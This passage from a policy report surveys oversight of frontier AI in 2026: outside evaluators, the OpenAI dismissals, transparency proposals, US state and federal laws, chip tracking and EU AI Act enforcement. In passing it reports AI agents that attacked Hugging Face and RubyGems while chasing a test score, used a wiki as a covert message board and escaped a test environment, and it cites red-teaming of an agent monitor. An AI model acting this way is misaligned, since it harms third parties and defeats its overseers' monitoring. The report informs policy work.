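Limited access can still produce useful results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. A company would have been unlikely to learn as much by asking its own staff to confirm that the monitoring worked.

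Critics also question the evaluators' independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but the AI company still decides which evaluators get access. This makes bank examiners a poor comparison, because a bank cannot turn them away.

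### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced its program, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

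The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

No outside body has published a finding on who is right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and the rule may also have been too strict for people whose work involved an outside evaluator. Either way, an employee who saw the dismissals would have reason to be careful about what to tell METR. The November terms give approved employees a clearer way to talk, but someone who wants to report a problem without the company's knowledge still cannot safely use it. An evaluator who hears no complaints from staff therefore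 cannot conclude that they have none.

### Total research transparency

Plan A would replace most of these negotiations with a general duty to publish. 80,000 Hours lists model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques among the things companies would have to reveal. Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at METR, describes an even broader rule in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, the public could see anything a company's AI researchers can see, including training code and charts of how results improve with more compute, and could run the same experiments. The model weights would stay secret from both the researchers and the public.

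Cotra's experience with a more limited system helps explain why she likes the idea. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered questions about the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR had to show in advance that each question was obviously connected to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering a danger it had not already thought of.

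Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them. When other experts saw the material, they raised many points the group had missed. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

Kokotajlo would accept independent auditors as a fallback but prefers publication, partly because he expects safety research to improve if scientists everywhere can study what companies are doing. He also argues that people deserve to know exactly what values companies put into AIs that may come to hold great power. An auditor could assure the public that a model had no hidden loyalties, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

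Auditors could do a narrower check without revealing a company's methods. If a treaty banned a particular way of training, auditors with full access to the company's records could look for it and publish only the result. This works when regulators already know what to ban, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they do not. She thinks the science of controlling AI is too immature for reliable standards, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

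She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, and scientists without a stake in faster AI could help set standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from one too friendly to the company. This would be even more useful in a treaty, because Chinese officials have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's verdict but could examine its evidence.

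Cotra does not expect governments to adopt total research transparency, because it would destroy much of the value of the companies' intellectual property and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. She expects a system of outside audits instead. She thinks audits could help a lot, though people would be less able than under total transparency to judge whether they could trust the most powerful AIs.

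### Would publishing methods help rivals?

Kokotajlo responds to the worry about China by saying that its intelligence services already steal most American methods. How much publication would reduce the American lead depends on how far he is right. It would reduce the lead by almost nothing if Chinese developers already had every important method, because the lead would then come from other advantages, such as more chips, but it could eliminate a lead that came entirely from secret methods. Cotra's view falls between these extremes, since she attributes large parts of the lead to both methods and compute.

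Anthropic's redactions are some evidence against the strong version of Kokotajlo's claim, because the company would have little reason to hide information its competitors already had. But it may have been thinking mainly of American competitors, which have no foreign intelligence service stealing secrets for them, and companies tend to keep secrets even when the benefit is small.

A leak also gives a rival less than publication would. A spy might copy the code for a successful training run, while a public record would include the failed experiments and the reasons researchers abandoned them. The public record would also arrive sooner and reach every developer, including any covert project. Existing leaks are therefore a reason to think publication would do less harm than it seems, but they do not show that the harm would be small.

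If theft is as common as Kokotajlo believes, however, secrecy does less good than its defenders suppose. It would keep the methods from independent scientists who might notice a danger in them, but not from Chinese intelligence.

Publication could speed up AI progress everywhere, because developers would no longer have to repeat each other's work. It might also discourage some research, since a company gains less from an expensive experiment if its competitors get the results for free. Plan A would contain any acceleration by capping capability. Without a cap, companies could use the published methods to race faster, so total research transparency makes more sense as part of a treaty than as a first step toward one.

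Companies could publish more about dangerous behavior before then. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained how the investigators worked but left out their code and prompts. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she can. Evidence about the speed of AI research is harder to separate from the methods behind that speed. A company could give that evidence confidentially to its own government, but a rival government would still have to take the conclusion on trust.

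## The debate in the United States

The federal government has already tried a reporting rule based on training compute. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require companies to report any model they were training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They had to explain how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP.

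Biden's order also covered hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total capacity. Few if any clusters were that large in 2023, but the largest sites now are. The requirement was the closest the United States has come to a chip registry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule making the reports quarterly. Because the reporting duty rested on an executive order, President Trump could end it on his own authority, and he revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The department never finished its rule.

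### California's reasons for disclosure

The next attempt came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, without supporting or opposing any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the evidence about AI is poor, because there is no rigorous science of testing it and companies reveal little about how they obtain data, secure their models or test them before release. A government that waited for proof of harm might therefore act too late. Bommasani and colleagues want policies that produce evidence, starting with a requirement that companies publish information about these practices. They would also protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test companies'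 claims, because a company may describe itself too favorably. They would add a system for reporting accidents, since even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent all of them. Existing regulators could then deal with many of the problems reported, without new powers over AI.

Some in the debate call regulatory thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to allow for changing what a threshold measures as well as the number it is set at. A law that used FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of compute) could then switch to another measure if compute stopped being a good guide to danger.

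These arguments support gathering information about frontier AI. They give much less guidance on what a state should do if a company truthfully reports that its next model is dangerous, and the law that followed has the same gap.

### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The total includes operations used for reinforcement learning and later changes to an existing model, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. DeepSeek-R1 would not have been covered, because its training used about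 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1/25 of the threshold.

Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and any restrictions. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days
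- summarize their risk assessments for each new model and say how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose

Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

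SB 53 legally requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which was previously voluntary. But companies still write the frameworks themselves, and because they can be held to the wording, they have a reason to keep it loose. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied this and argued that the group had misread the framework.

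The law defines an incident narrowly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single event. A developer must report actual harm from such a risk. It must also report a loss of control or a theft of weights, but only if somebody dies or is injured. Even if nobody is hurt, it must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had no duty to report its model's attack on Hugging Face because the attack hurt nobody and the model was trying to get a high score on a test.

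Protection for whistleblowers has a similar limit. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who reported the same danger to METR would have to rely on other protections.

SB 53's main omission for anyone preparing a treaty is compute. The law uses the size of a training run to decide who must report, but it does not make developers publish that size, count their chips or disclose how much of their research AI now does. The incident reports and internal-use summaries that companies file with the emergency office are also exempt from California's public records law. The office does not have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many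 companies have filed or what they reported.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies and models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027, according to a Fox News opinion article. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws with a draft federal bill from June 2026.

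| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes | Yes, every six months, by licensed auditors |
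| Company filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The federal and state penalties are hard to compare. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal ones may be weaker, because the states do not clearly cap what a company can owe for a single day. But for a 30-day violation, a company could owe $30 million under the federal draft and $1 million in California if a court there treated it as one violation.

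Laws of this kind have some support on the right. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, according to CSIS. The most bitter argument in Washington has been over which level of government should write the rules.

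### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws, that is, to override them with federal law. Their proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal rules to replace state ones. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

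President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with listed laws and asked the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The order could not cancel state laws, which only Congress or a court can do, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

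The economic case for preemption is that large states end up setting rules for the whole country. Thierer, testifying at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, counted more than 1,000 AI bills across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. A company that sells nationwide has to follow the strictest state's rules, so legislators in California and New York would be writing rules for people who cannot vote there. He compares this to the United States shooting itself in the foot at the start of a race.

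His count includes bills on every use of AI, which makes it a poor guide to frontier rules. The three frontier laws are so similar that a company could comply with all of them by writing one framework and meeting the shortest deadline. A better argument for national rules on frontier models is that the same model runs in every state, and the damage from a loss of control would not stop at a border. State officials also lack access to classified intelligence and cannot negotiate with China. If the United States ever has to show a rival what its companies are doing, a federal agency will have to collect the information.

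Opponents of preemption point out that the states acted while Congress did not. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that Congress should set "a strong floor" and let states add to it, and warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The revocation of Biden's order supports them, since a company subject only to federal rules would have been freed of its reporting duties immediately. A federal statute would be harder to repeal than an order, but an administration that disliked it could still neglect to enforce it, and under preemption no state could fill the gap.

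The speed of AI progress is another reason for caution. If Congress passed a three-year ban on state rules in early 2027, the ban would last until 2030. States could not respond during the years when Kokotajlo thinks AI research could become fully automated, unless Congress changed the law in time.

### The bills in Congress

The June draft in the table, called the Great American AI Act, came from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would make the leading state rules on transparency, audits and retaliation against whistleblowers national standards. It would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but let them regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that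 a safety group immediately called the draft too weak on the dangers of advanced AI.

The line between development and use is hard to draw. A state can tell companies how to offer a chatbot to children, but if complying requires retraining the model, a court might decide that the state is regulating development. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are the laws that would most clearly have been blocked.

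The federal draft would have replaced New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with one of 15 days. Its definition of an incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it did not require anyone to have been hurt, so an escape like the one at OpenAI would have been more likely to count. Californians would have gained regular audits, which SB 53 does not require. The draft also partly addressed the strongest criticism of state disclosure laws, because licensed auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were good enough, as well as whether it had followed its own plan.

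Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the frontier part of it as the FRONTIER Act in July. The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan's office promised "a single, clear national standard" in its release, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited an AI that had escaped its developer's test environment that same week.

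The bill sorts developers by size, measured partly by their spending on AI development. Spending includes the experiments that a threshold on one training run leaves out, and the bill text published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) counts training, modification, security and evaluation. A spending measure would work less well for a newcomer that matched the leading developers cheaply. All frontier developers would publish a report with each model, large ones would also report catastrophic risks from internal use, and very large ones would also undergo independent audits. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce the law themselves, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a section-by-section summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

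The revised preemption clause is narrower. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, states could not create new duties for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI. But those three areas are the core of the state frontier laws, so the change protects rules on chatbots and hiring more than future laws like SB 53. In return, the federal government would gain a power no state has, to issue emergency orders. Anyone who violated one could face a $10 million civil penalty or up to ten years in prison.

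The changes won over some critics. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of the AI auditing organization AVERI called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date". Americans for Responsible Innovation was more reserved in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Senators have discussed going further. In September, Reuters reported on a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes the report, the bill would also let the government stop the release of a dangerous model and would override state AI laws. This is a more serious trade than the one in 2025, because states would give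 up their disclosure rules in exchange for a federal power to act on what disclosure reveals. In its letter two days later, the coalition asked for standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to do more.

A third proposal would give the coalition most of that. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Each party is divided over preempting state laws. Maloy, a Republican, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, while Trahan, a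 Democrat, is sponsoring a bill that restricts the states.

None of these proposals is law. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but saw no quick route to legislation. Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. This could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the variety of state laws, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). President Trump can still veto a bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal law will probably need Republican support, which will likely require preempting some state laws.

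### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Every serious federal proposal needs an office that can understand what the companies send it. The obvious candidate is CAISI, the testing center inside the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's commerce secretary renamed it in June 2025 and gave it more work on national security and competition. No law establishes the center, so a later secretary could close it as easily as Trump's secretary renamed it.

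In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorize money for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law. The June draft of the Great American AI Act was more specific, with $300 million for three years of work on frontier models, according to Gizmodo. If Congress spread it evenly, the center would get $100 million a year, more than the $84 million the Institute for Progress considers the minimum.

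CAISI's powers matter as much as its budget. Under an executive order of June 2026, some frontier developers can give the government their models before release so it can test them for threats to national security and cybersecurity. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company can withdraw when it has something to hide. Under the June draft, CAISI would have received incident reports and could have ordered extra audits after an accident. The FRONTIER Act would instead send the reports to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. A more senior official would then handle the subject, but the new post would take time to set up.

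The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to advise senior officials directly and to write guidelines in advance for managing sudden jumps in AI capabilities. American negotiators could then also draw on staff who had already examined the companies' evidence.

### Chips

Federal chip policy has focused on keeping chips out of China and made much less effort to count those in the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries. Large data center operators could have gained easier access by accepting security and reporting conditions, and their reports would have given the government a partial record of American chips abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

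The government has since loosened some controls, but its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires sellers to verify their customers. The rule has therefore improved records of legal sales, though it does not help find smuggled chips.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would address chip diversion directly. The original bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on every controlled AI chip that is exported. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that somebody had moved, diverted or tampered with a chip. The department would also study whether to add stronger security features later.

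Supporters can defend the bill without mentioning a treaty, because it would help enforce existing export controls. It might even allow more exports, since officials could approve a sale to Malaysia with less fear that the chips would end up in Shanghai. Opponents fear that foreign customers will see any tracking device as an American backdoor and buy from Huawei instead. That fear is reasonable even if the device can only report its location, because customers would have to believe that it does nothing else.

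The bill would be only a partial step toward compute accounting, because it would record where US chips are in other countries but leave out the chips at home, which make up most of the AI compute sold in recent years. China would have no reason to accept that as a shared record. A registry of domestic chips would need a separate law or a new version of Biden's cluster rule. Neither the state laws nor the published summaries of the federal frontier bills include such a registry.

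Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are another gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to chip rentals over the internet. The Institute for Progress also wants the Commerce Department to track where American companies sell their chips, which would provide the first entries for a registry.

### What the government can already do

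The order against Claude that Kokotajlo cites is separate from another dispute between the administration and Anthropic. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In that dispute the government was a customer, free to stop buying, whereas Kokotajlo describes officials using the far greater power of a regulator to prevent a company from serving other people.

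If his account is right, officials were willing to restrict a model without waiting for Congress. It is less clear that they could do so repeatedly. Congress has passed no general law that lets an agency license or block AI models, and senators have drafted one, which suggests that existing powers do not clearly cover it. A company that challenged such an order could argue that officials had stretched a law meant for something else. But a company might still obey, because it needs export permissions and federal goodwill.

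An order against one model can address a particular danger, but it leaves every competitor free to continue. It does not slow frontier development as a whole or produce the regular information that a treaty would need. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline would give such orders a firmer legal basis, but could also limit them to the dangers Congress named.

Some groups have gone to court rather than wait for either branch to act. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Public Citizen had also signed the September letter asking the Senate for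 binding standards.

The plaintiffs want a court to order roughly what supporters of a halt want from a treaty, but the order could bind only companies within the court's jurisdiction, so Chinese developers could soon catch up. A judge may also be reluctant to settle a question of national policy under a consumer protection law. Even an unsuccessful suit could lead to disclosure if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents.

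| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Requires safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Enacted, takes effect in 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with outside audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| December 2025 executive order | Directs federal lawsuits and funding pressure against state AI laws | Issued, but cannot cancel state laws by itself |
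| June 2026 executive order | Invites developers to submit models for federal testing | In force, voluntary |
| January 2026 export rule | Allows case-by-case sales of some AI chips to China, with checks | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | National disclosure and audits, with limits on state rules | Pending in House committees |
| CAISI bill | Puts the federal testing center into law | Pending, approved by a House committee |
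| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block models, override of state laws | Pending, under negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal floor that states may exceed, with emergency powers | Pending, outline only |
| Chip Security Act | Location checks on exported AI chips | Pending |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | Would block development of the most advanced models | Pending, filed in November |
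| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Would have stopped states from regulating AI | Stalled, rejected by the Senate 99–1 in 2025 |
| 2023 federal reporting rule | Required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |

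## The debate in Europe

The European Union already enforces much of what American advocates are asking Congress to pass. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to record their training compute, assess severe risks, secure their models and report serious incidents to a regulator. American and Chinese companies must also comply if they want European customers. The Act does not create a chip registry or limit how capable a model may be.

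### A frontier model under the AI Act

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American thresholds. The illustrative model from earlier, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is twelve times over the line. Its 100,000 chips would cross the threshold on the third day of a 35-day run:

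10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a run this large would know before it started. Even one that claimed not to know would have to give notice by day 17, about halfway through the run. The developer could argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also use other grounds to designate models, so it could designate one below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1.

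| Duty | What the developer in the example would have to do |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Record the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the training time, the energy used and the model's design, and hand this over if the AI Office asks |
| Evaluation | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| Risk management | Assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control |
| Incident reports | Tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay" and explain the remedy |
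| Security | Protect the model and the data center against theft and misuse |

Unlike California's SB 53, the EU AI Act gives a regulator access to training compute figures for models from several countries, which would be a useful start for an international record. But the documentation is confidential, and it describes one model at a time, so it would not show how many chips a company has or how much of its compute goes to research. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, the AI a rival government would most want to know about.

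Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Cornelißen explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

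### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a voluntary code with the details. About 1,000 people took part. The EU AI Act Newsletter cited reports that technology companies and the US Mission to the EU had pressured the Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, two months late. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

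Under the safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. During development it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, for example after a certain amount of training compute. Before release it sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the model safe enough. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

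The code sets deadlines for incident reports:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights to the outside
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Unlike California's law, the code covers stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, so regulators could learn of a loss of control before it caused any harm.

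The main weakness is that companies still choose what counts as acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety also depends on judgments that companies do not have to disclose as decisions, such as which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices, which would let outsiders compare companies without requiring every company to choose the same way.

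OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts, especially the copyright chapter, harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers.

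Meta was right that the code is more detailed than the Act. But the Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, so refusing to sign changes only how a company proves that it complies. The Commission has said companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, could ask for information but not compel anyone to provide it in the first year after the duties took effect in August 2025. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported an official's complaint that the larger companies had been hesitant to share information, even the legally required summary of training data.

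Since August 2, 2026, the European AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model in Europe. It prefers to begin with technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Another regulation sets out how companies must open their models to testing and how the office chooses outside experts; its text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

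Few people are available to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies, most of which had not already been talking to the office. Companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions.

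A series of incidents then tested the reporting rules. OpenAI told the office about its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). But Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission confirmed this on September 7 but would not say when the report had arrived, according to Cornelißen. OpenAI filed no formal report on its agents' May attack on RubyGems, a software distribution service, a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

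On September 11, another Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the office had sent formal requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. They included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The public record up to early December shows requests and talks, but no fine or recall.

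### Models that are still being tested

The two companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the tests. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the developer should manage systemic risks from then on. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

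Herbosch, who sits on the AI Office's scientific panel, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the rules. The hardest case would be a model that a company never sells and uses only to speed up its own research, which is also the case that matters most to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. If the lawyers are right, the office could know very little about such models, even if it knows a great deal about the ones Europeans use.

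Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that Hungary's technology minister wants a European team of experts, called FAST, to join companies' work while they are still developing and testing a model. The team could assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development. The minister also wants the EU to initiate an international agreement, and says companies' voluntary promises are not enough.

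Giving European officials the power to stop a training run would go well beyond requiring disclosure, and would give them more authority over frontier AI than any American regulator now has. But most of the runs take place in the United States, so the officials would need the cooperation of companies there and probably of the US government. Europe could threaten to close its market to a company that refused, though the threat would be weaker against a company that did not sell its most valuable model.

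The Commission's approach is softer. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has meanwhile postponed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify digital rules, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many duties on "high-risk" AI systems were due to begin. High-risk systems are those with sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and policing. The table combines the Act's original timetable with the new dates from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

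| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
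| Power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

Supporters of the delay said businesses could not comply with rules that had not been fully explained. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. National governments were also late. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

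In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European AI companies, which were already behind American and Chinese ones.

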